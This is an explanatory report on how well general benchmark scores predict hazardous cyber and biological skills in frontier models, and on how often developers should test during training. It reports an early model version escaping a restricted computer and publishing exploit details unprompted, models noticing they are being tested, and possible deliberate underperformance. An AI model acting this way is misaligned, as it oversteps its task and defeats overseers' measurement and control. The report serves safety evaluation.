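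Epoch AI also found a second component in the variation left after the first, though it was only just larger than chance would produce. It gave high weights to agentic benchmarks and negative weights to vision tests and the hardest mathematics test. The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". So a model can be relatively strong at using tools and weak at advanced mathematics, or the reverse, when its developer concentrates on one of them.

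Some of the remaining variation is noise. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard because such rankings contain substantial measurement error, which makes real differences in ability hard to distinguish from noise.

### Hazard tests and general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of the link between ordinary benchmark scores and hazardous skills. They examined which safety benchmarks measure only general ability. They used the first principal component of 12 ordinary benchmarks as a general score for 26 chat models, then compared it with the models' results on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. The table shows rank correlations, which Ren and colleagues report as negative because they count a low WMDP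 score as safer.

| WMDP subject | Correlation with general score | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.86 | 0.86 |

These correlations are strong. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.82 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams.

Even so, with a correlation of 0.86 across 26 models, a prediction of a model's cybersecurity rank from its general score would typically be off by about four places. That hardly matters across models ranging from half a billion to more than a hundred billion parameters, as these did. But a developer usually compares a new model with the previous one, and those may be only a few places apart.

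WMDP also tests only knowledge. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models, released over 41 months, on chemical and biological hazards. It measured each model's knowledge, its resistance to an automated attacker pressing for help, and the usability of its answers when that resistance failed. Knowledge rose within every model family, as the earlier result would predict. Resistance improved in some families but not others, and the usability of the answers did not fall.

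The correlations between the three measures ranged from 0.33 to 0.56. With only 12 models, even 0.56 falls just short of statistical significance. A general score is therefore a fairly good proxy for hazardous knowledge, but a poor one for what an attacker could get out of the model.

A harmless skill in the same field may give a better warning. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) checked whether biological sequences generated by 32 models were likely to have hazardous functions. It reports a rank correlation of 0.82 between that risk and the models' general ability to generate valid sequences, and a correlation close to zero between the risk and how often the models refused. The risk and ability scores both seem to come from the same series of checks, which may explain part of the 0.82 correlation.

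### From many models to one training run

None of these correlations shows that training a particular model on something else will improve a hazardous skill. Developers train larger and newer models with more data and computation, and on many kinds of task at once, which is enough to make scores on almost everything rise together.

Suppose three models of increasing size score 20%, 50% and 80% on mathematics, and 10%, 40% and 70% on exploitation, so the two scores are perfectly correlated. The developer then trains a copy of the middle model on mathematics, which raises its mathematics score to 60% but leaves its exploitation score at 40%. With this copy added as a fourth model, the correlation is still 0.98, even though the training did not improve exploitation.

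Model size may be the main reason for the agreement. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in analyses of this kind mostly reflects model size. When he accounted for size separately in the statistical model, that factor disappeared. Model size stays fixed during a single reinforcement learning run, so this source of agreement is absent.

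Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own correlations. Its data on one test cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark. When a test covers only recent models, its ranking can more easily differ from those of other tests.

Experiments on small models show that two benchmark scores can be only weakly linked within a training run. GPQA-Diamond and a mock version of the AIME have two of the three largest weights in Epoch AI's first component, so their scores rise together across released models. But training on mathematics raised the AIME scores of both Yin and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model and Huan and colleagues' larger one, while raising the GPQA-Diamond score of only the larger. How two skills move together within a run seems to depend on the model and the training recipe, and a correlation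 across released models contains no information about either.

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce the same benchmark data. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer can only improve performance on all of them at once. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. A general score would give good warning of a rise in hazardous skills in the deep world, but in the contingent world it would miss any skill that improved alone.

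Epoch AI suggests telling the worlds apart by finding an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for and checking whether it follows the common factor. The withheld-training comparisons come close to this test. Exploitation improved sharply from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 although Anthropic deliberately trained neither on cyber tasks, which is some evidence for the deep world. The index also rose relative to its historical trend, with Opus 4.8 on the trend and Opus 5 above it.

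### Equal scores, unequal skills

The comparison of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 departs most clearly from the common trend. Anthropic's index put Opus 5 at 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Mythos 5 at 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4), a statistical tie. But Opus 5 produced a full Firefox exploit in 52% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 88%. A developer who relied on the index would have expected about the same hazard from both.

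The index is too imprecise for this to prove that exploitation is independent of general ability. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, going from 52% to 88% would take about 9 index points, and the intervals are 8 to 9 points wide. If Mythos 5 were really several points ahead, the gap in exploits would be much less surprising. The scores are also based on different numbers of benchmarks, 40 for Opus 5 and 67 for Mythos 5. Developers still have a practical problem, because models can differ greatly in how many working attacks they produce even when the index can't detect a difference between them.

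Reinforcement learning on reasoning may be weakening the common factor in benchmark scores. In Krakauer's analysis of four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among four models released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. A second component explained most of the rest, and Krakauer suggests that it separates long reasoning from recall. Four models are far too few to settle the matter, because with so few the first component must explain at least a third of the variation even if the tests are unrelated.

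### When the tests run out

A hazard test can also stop detecting increases in skill once models reach its maximum score. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 35 of the 40 security puzzles in Cybench, which come from hacking competitions, and the model solved each one in all ten attempts.

The previous model, Opus 4.6, had already scored 96% on Cybench, so it looked almost the same as Mythos Preview on that test. On the harder ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 built 15 working exploits and Mythos Preview built 157. Cheng and colleagues write that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared within weeks, but a developer relying on existing tests would have had no useful score on the day of the announcement.

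The highest achievable score is often below 100%, because some tasks are faulty or impossible. Epoch AI found that about 5% of the descriptions in CyberGym were too vague to identify the intended flaw. ExploitGym estimates that only 60% to 70% of its flaws could lead to a full exploit, so a model that scores 65% on it could already have solved every task that can be solved.

Developers have little time before a new test saturates. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes the Stanford AI Index's statement that tests meant to last for years now saturate in months. She also reports that David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, said his firm's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin sells AI-driven security testing, so Slater benefits if static tests look obsolete.

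Ceilings also affect the general index. Anthropic found that most of the benchmarks in the index were below Mythos Preview's ability level, which widened the error bars on its score. The index is therefore least precise for the strongest models, whose hazardous skills matter most.

Tests that are still too hard cause the opposite problem. Suppose a hazard test has a difficulty of 165 and a slope of 0.3, and each new model gains 5 index points:

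| Model's index | Expected score on the hazard test |
|---|---|
| 145 | 0.2% |
| 150 | 1% |
| 155 | 5% |
| 160 | 18% |
| 165 | 50% |
| 170 | 82% |

General ability rises at a constant rate, but the hazard score stays near zero for three models and then climbs to 82% over the next three. Steady progress looks sudden if the test counts only tasks above a certain difficulty. Scott Alexander makes this point about Cybench, where the best score went from 17% to 100% in eighteen months, in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude Mythos #3*. Mowshowitz replies that the harder tasks are sometimes the ones that matter, so a steady rise in ability can still have a sudden effect.

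In principle, a developer who knew the difficulty and slope of a hazard test could use the general index to forecast the rise in its scores. But while every model scores zero, the data fit any difficulty well above current models' ability, so the developer can't tell whether the rise is one release away or five.

### Using a general score as an alarm

A jump in a general score is a good reason to run hazard tests before release, even if the developer didn't train the model on anything hazardous. A flat score is weaker evidence that hazardous skills haven't risen, since a model could improve at exploitation while its average over 40 or more benchmarks barely moves. If one of 40 equally weighted tests rises by 30 points and the others stay level, the average rises by only 0.75 points.

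An index built only from tests in one hazardous field would dilute a rise in hazardous skills much less. Epoch AI's cyber index is an example, but it also shows the limits of this approach. Epoch AI published it in June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and credits new benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym with making that model's lead visible.

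## Could hazardous skills rise unnoticed while a model trains on harmless tasks?

Hazardous skills could rise unnoticed, and how likely this is depends mostly on which skills the developer tests. Anthropic and OpenAI both test for skill at cyberattacks and biological weapons, so they would probably notice a large rise in either before public release, though perhaps only after staff had started using the model. A rise in a skill that nobody tests regularly could go unnoticed for much longer.

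The case for concern has four premises:

1. Training on harmless tasks can improve a hazardous skill.
2. The improvement can be large between one test and the next.
3. The tests can miss it, because they are too small, too late or aimed at other skills.
4. Staff can use a model inside the company before full testing ends.

If all four hold, a company could be running a model with a dangerous skill that nobody has measured.

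### From harmless practice to a hazardous skill

The evidence is strongest for cyberattacks, since Opus 5 became much better at exploiting software although Anthropic avoided training it on cyber tasks.

Some of the gain may have come from security lessons hidden in ordinary programming tasks. That matters little here, because a model that learned exploitation from bug reports is as dangerous as one that learned it from algebra, and in both cases the developer believed the training was harmless.

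Biology is less clear, because Anthropic has not said whether it left biology out of Opus 5's training, and training small models on mathematics usually had little effect on their medical scores. Comparing gradients might help predict other gains, but only in skills where the model already has some success.

### Jumps between tests

Capabilities can increase sharply between releases. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the gap in ability between that model and Opus 4.6 as larger than the gap between earlier releases. The number of working Firefox exploits rose from two with Opus 4.6 to 181 with Mythos Preview.

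Anthropic's first safety policy called for a "6x scaling buffer", a margin meant to leave room for further growth in training before a model became dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that margin, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence, according to the policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might need numerical predictions later.

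A skill that jumps between two releases may have risen gradually during training. Releases can be several months apart, and a developer who tested a checkpoint every week might have seen a steady rise. There is little public evidence from within training runs. AISI tested two Mythos Preview checkpoints, but made too few attempts to distinguish a sharp rise from a gradual one or from luck.

### Untrained does not mean unwatched

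A developer can leave a skill out of training and still test it closely, as Anthropic did with Opus 5 and cyberattacks. But a developer may also train a model on general research and engineering without testing whether that makes it better at weapons design.

The gaps in testing are easiest to see by looking at each skill separately. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses severe risks as the law requires, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* covers the areas that OpenAI considered too poorly understood for regular testing in 2025.

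| Hazardous skill | State of testing |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Anthropic and OpenAI both test it; AISI adds simulated network attacks |
| Biological weapons | Anthropic and OpenAI both test it |
| Chemical weapons | OpenAI gives biological tests priority because the possible harm is greater |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | OpenAI says it cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting |
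| Manipulating public opinion | Anthropic tests whether a model can run an influence campaign alone; OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring after release |
| Research on weapons, robotics and energy | Anthropic includes these in a risk threshold but for now evaluates only AI research |
| Self-replication, deliberate underperformance, bypassing safety mechanisms | OpenAI classed these as research areas, according to The Decoder; Anthropic runs some tests of evading safeguards |

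Research on weapons and robotics is probably the most worrying gap in testing. Much of that work is calculation, simulation and programming, which are close to the skills RLVR trains. Anthropic says it is starting with AI research because that is easier to assess and probably suits current models better. It also argues that automating AI research could make all the other threats develop faster. These are sensible reasons to test AI research first, but the other fields have no regular test in the meantime.

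The nuclear gap is less urgent because, as OpenAI points out, a weapon also requires fissile material and specialized equipment, which a model can't supply. Persuasion has less in common with mathematics, so training on mathematics is less likely to improve it, though training on chat might.

Existing tests can also miss a rise, especially once models reach the maximum score. When assessing Mythos Preview, Anthropic had to rely on noisy trends and staff impressions, and late in the process it found mistakes that could have led it to underestimate the model. In its 2024 review, Anthropic found that some evaluations did not use basic methods for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts.

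### What sets off a test

Developers can decide when to test a model based on releases, elapsed time, training compute, or signs of ability. Most use a mixture.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a company policy separate from its governance framework, tracks biological and chemical skills, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets levels of ability that call for stricter safeguards. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act.

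| Document | What sets off testing or a risk analysis | Would a gain from harmless training do so? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Release of a significantly more capable model; a much riskier model in internal use; a general report every 3–6 months | Yes at release, if the model is significantly more capable overall; for internal models, only for some risks |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Deployment | Yes, at deployment |
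| OpenAI's preparedness framework | Signs that a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level | Yes, once someone sees the signs |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Signs that a model has reached a "tracked" or "critical" level | Yes, once someone sees the signs |
| European Commission's chapter | Points the developer chooses, such as a date, an amount of compute or a stage of training; a full assessment before sale | Yes, if one of the chosen points follows the gain |

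None of these triggers depends on what the model practised, so they apply to accidental gains as well as deliberate ones. A trigger based on ability works only if someone measures that ability, but a trigger based on time or stage of training works even when nobody suspects a gain.

Total training compute is a poor trigger for testing during reinforcement learning. If a developer tests whenever total compute doubles, a reinforcement learning stage that adds only 20% to the total won't trigger a test, however much the model improves.

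Anthropic's rules for internal models leave a narrower gap. The company has to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment (acting against its developers' intentions) or from automated research. Unlike the rule for public releases, this rule doesn't cover chemical and biological risks. The policy also has no separate threshold for cyberattack skill, although that skill could increase the risk from a misaligned model. Anthropic does more than these triggers require. It tests cyber skill, and says it generally evaluates several snapshots of a model during training and considers the trend across them as well as the final scores.

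Under OpenAI's preparedness framework, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). A company must therefore test models during training, since it can't protect a Critical model in development without knowing that it is Critical. Yet *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the new version, points out that OpenAI had not specified how it would respond to Critical models when it revised the policy in 2025.

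Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning evaluations as the core of its process, and in April 2026 it moved towards earlier warnings by adding the tracked levels. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the change, these levels trigger an assessment when a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical.

The European code comes closest to requiring regular tests during training. Developers who sign it commit to light tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points they must describe and justify. If the results look worrying, they widen the assessment or carry out a full one. They also commit to open-ended testing for unexpected abilities, and to a safety margin that allows for later improvement and for tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability. But the code is voluntary, and a developer could choose trigger points that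 are too far apart.

As OpenAI describes it, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act also requires developers to have a framework documenting how they assess, manage and mitigate catastrophic risks. OpenAI's own framework commits it to running a suite of tests before deployment. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. If a model gained biological skill during training, the framework would therefore require a scheduled test only when OpenAI prepared to deploy the model.

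Smaller developers may test less often. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists nine policies that specify how often to run evaluations. Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA had published policies by then, but theirs are not on the list.

### Internal use before full testing

Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. It had previously let staff use a snapshot as soon as the tests run during training looked acceptable. This time, rapid progress during training worried the company enough to add a 24-hour review before staff could use it.

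During the review, only a small group could use the model as an agent. Teams ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests, checked whether the model was underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities, and tried to persuade it to steal its own parameters. They found no sign of consistent harmful goals and recommended going ahead.

The review missed the worst behaviour. Anthropic later recorded a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. In one test, a simulated user asked an early version to escape from a restricted computer and send a message to the researcher. The model built a multi-step exploit to reach the internet, then posted details of the exploit on several obscure public websites without being asked. It did not gain access to its own parameters or any internal system, but the episode shows how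 better exploitation skills can matter before a model is released.

Anthropic admitted that it did not know how much risk these versions posed when it first deployed them. Its automated tests could not imitate long sessions on networked computers, and a single day was too short to reveal rare behaviour.

Even so, Mythos Preview only partly supports the argument. Anthropic noticed during training that the model was unusually capable and acted on that, but it failed to foresee how the model would behave with those abilities.

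OpenAI similarly announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a model called Astra and was slowing work on it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment, with the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run still on hold. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* the Critical rating, the company's first.

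OpenAI therefore spotted the skill while the model was still in development. It did not say in its account of the slowdown whether Astra had practised security tasks, so the case shows that a developer can notice a dangerous skill in time, but not whether that skill transferred from other training.

OpenAI also extended its automated monitoring from the runs it considered riskiest to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models above a certain ability. The systems aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. This kind of monitoring catches a model that attacks something, but it would miss one that could build an attack and never tries to, so it can't replace tests of ability.

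### How many attempts a test needs

A test during training is useful only if it includes enough tasks to detect a change. Suppose a model's true success rate on hacking tasks rises from 10% at one checkpoint to 20% at the next. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the increase (the test's power) and only a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (its significance level).

The number of independent attempts needed at each checkpoint is

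*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates and *p̄* is their average. The constants 1.96 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. With rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the first square root is 0.505 and the second is 0.5. The bracket is then about 1.411, its square is 1.99, and dividing by 0.01 gives 199 attempts at each checkpoint.

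One pass over 40 tasks would usually miss the change. The model would solve about four tasks at the first checkpoint and eight at the second. If it solved exactly four the first time, it would need to solve 11 the second time for the difference to be statistically significant.

The size of the change makes an enormous difference:

| Change in true success rate | Attempts needed at each checkpoint | Chance of detecting it with 40 attempts |
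|---|---|---|
| 10% to 12% | 3,841 | 5% |
| 10% to 20% | 199 | 24% |
| 10% to 30% | 62 | 61% |
| 10% to 50% | 20 | 98% |

A test with 40 tasks would catch a jump like the one in Firefox exploits between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but it would probably miss the early part of a gradual rise. A developer interested only in increases could use a one-sided statistical test, which reduces the number of attempts needed to detect a doubling from 199 to 157.

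Scores of zero need the same care, because a model that fails 40 independent attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 7% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, an attacker who could make a hundred attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

### What repeated attempts can fix

Running 40 tasks five times gives 200 attempts, but not 200 independent trials. If a model always solves four of the tasks and never solves the others, five passes give 20 successes out of 200, which contains no more information than one pass.

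Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 when success on one attempt says nothing about another attempt at the same task, and 1 when every attempt at a task has the same result. For *m* tasks with *k* attempts each,

effective number of independent attempts = *mk* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

With 40 tasks, five attempts at each and a correlation of 0.5 between attempts at the same task, the 200 attempts are equivalent to about 67 independent ones. Unlimited attempts at those 40 tasks would be equivalent to only 80. At that correlation, a developer would need at least 100 tasks to reach the equivalent of 199 independent attempts.

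This formula is too pessimistic if the developer uses the same tasks at both checkpoints, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out. Repeated attempts can measure quite precisely how much the model has improved on those 40 tasks. They also help reveal skills the model shows only rarely, such as solving a task once in fifty attempts.

More attempts at the same tasks don't make them more representative. If all 40 involve memory errors in one kind of program, the developer doesn't learn whether the model can attack company networks. Repeating tasks also doesn't help when they are too easy or too hard, or when the test software prevents the model from showing its ability.

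### A cheap monitoring design

A developer could run a small test in every hazardous domain throughout training and save the expensive tests for when a score moves. It might work like this:

1. Before the run starts, test the model in each domain, including those that nobody expects the training to affect. Use some tasks that give credit for partial progress, because the parts of a skill may improve before the whole.
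2. At each regular checkpoint, repeat the test with the same prompts, tools and time limits, on a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests.
3. Compare each score with the one from the start of the run as well as the previous one. A rise from 10% to 20% in five steps of two points would be almost invisible from one checkpoint to the next.
4. If a score passes a limit set in advance, or if general ability jumps, run a fuller test with more tasks, more attempts and human experts.
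5. Keep the new checkpoint away from most staff until the fuller test ends.

The small tests would take 12,000 attempts if they covered six domains, with 100 tasks per domain and two attempts per task at each of ten checkpoints. If each attempt used 100,000 tokens, about as many as the long office tasks took in Mehta and colleagues' experiment, the total would be 1.2 billion tokens. Huan and colleagues' training run on a small model probably involved about 1.1 million attempts, though much shorter ones.

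Even if a model's skills did not change, 60 comparisons with the start of the run at the 5% significance level would produce about three false signals, and roughly half of those would be apparent declines in skill. Repeating the small test with fresh tasks would eliminate most of them. A run that starts from a raw pretrained model could produce more false signals, because the model's answers become tidier early in training.

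The design has practical difficulties. A program can check whether an attack works, but nobody can quickly check most laboratory plans, so the biology test would have to rely on questions with known answers. The test tasks must also stay out of the training data. Cyber tests need well-isolated computers, and waiting for these can delay work. After OpenAI tightened its security rules in August 2026, it still had many Astra workloads on hold while it moved them to safer systems, though it gave safety work priority.

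### Is testing at release enough?

A good test before release may be enough to guard against misuse by outsiders, who can't use an unreleased model unless they steal it. Anthropic found Mythos Preview's cyber skill before release and gave the model only to selected partners, so this safeguard worked in the case with the largest jump in skill.

Frequent testing can also make tests worse. In 2024, Anthropic finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said the delay had given its teams time to draw out more of the model's ability, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. This is a good reason not to run the full set of tests every few weeks, but a weaker reason to avoid small automated tests, which take little staff time once built.

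The compute required is probably not decisive either. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring of model behaviour adds about 20% to the inference compute it monitors, and it has accepted that overhead. Small ability tests would normally need far less compute.

Release testing does little about risks inside the company, where a model may have access to valuable systems for weeks before anyone outside can use it. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that tests before deployment can't be the main means of control, and that developers should release models in stages and monitor them in use. They note that Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only in internal use, and that in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested.

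Their evidence mostly concerns how a model behaves, which is harder to test than what it can do. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, but it can't solve a hacking task that is beyond its ability. It could still fail on purpose, so OpenAI and other developers have reason to treat a single measurement as a minimum estimate of its ability. Monitoring a deployed model would also be a slow way to discover a new skill, since the first evidence might be an attack.

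Time is the main practical reason to start testing earlier. OpenAI confirmed that Astra had Critical cyber ability 25 days after finding that it couldn't rule this out. Because the first signs appeared during development, the company could run extra tests and strengthen its safeguards before release. A developer who first saw the same signs in a release test would have to delay the launch by several weeks or go ahead without knowing whether the model had the ability.
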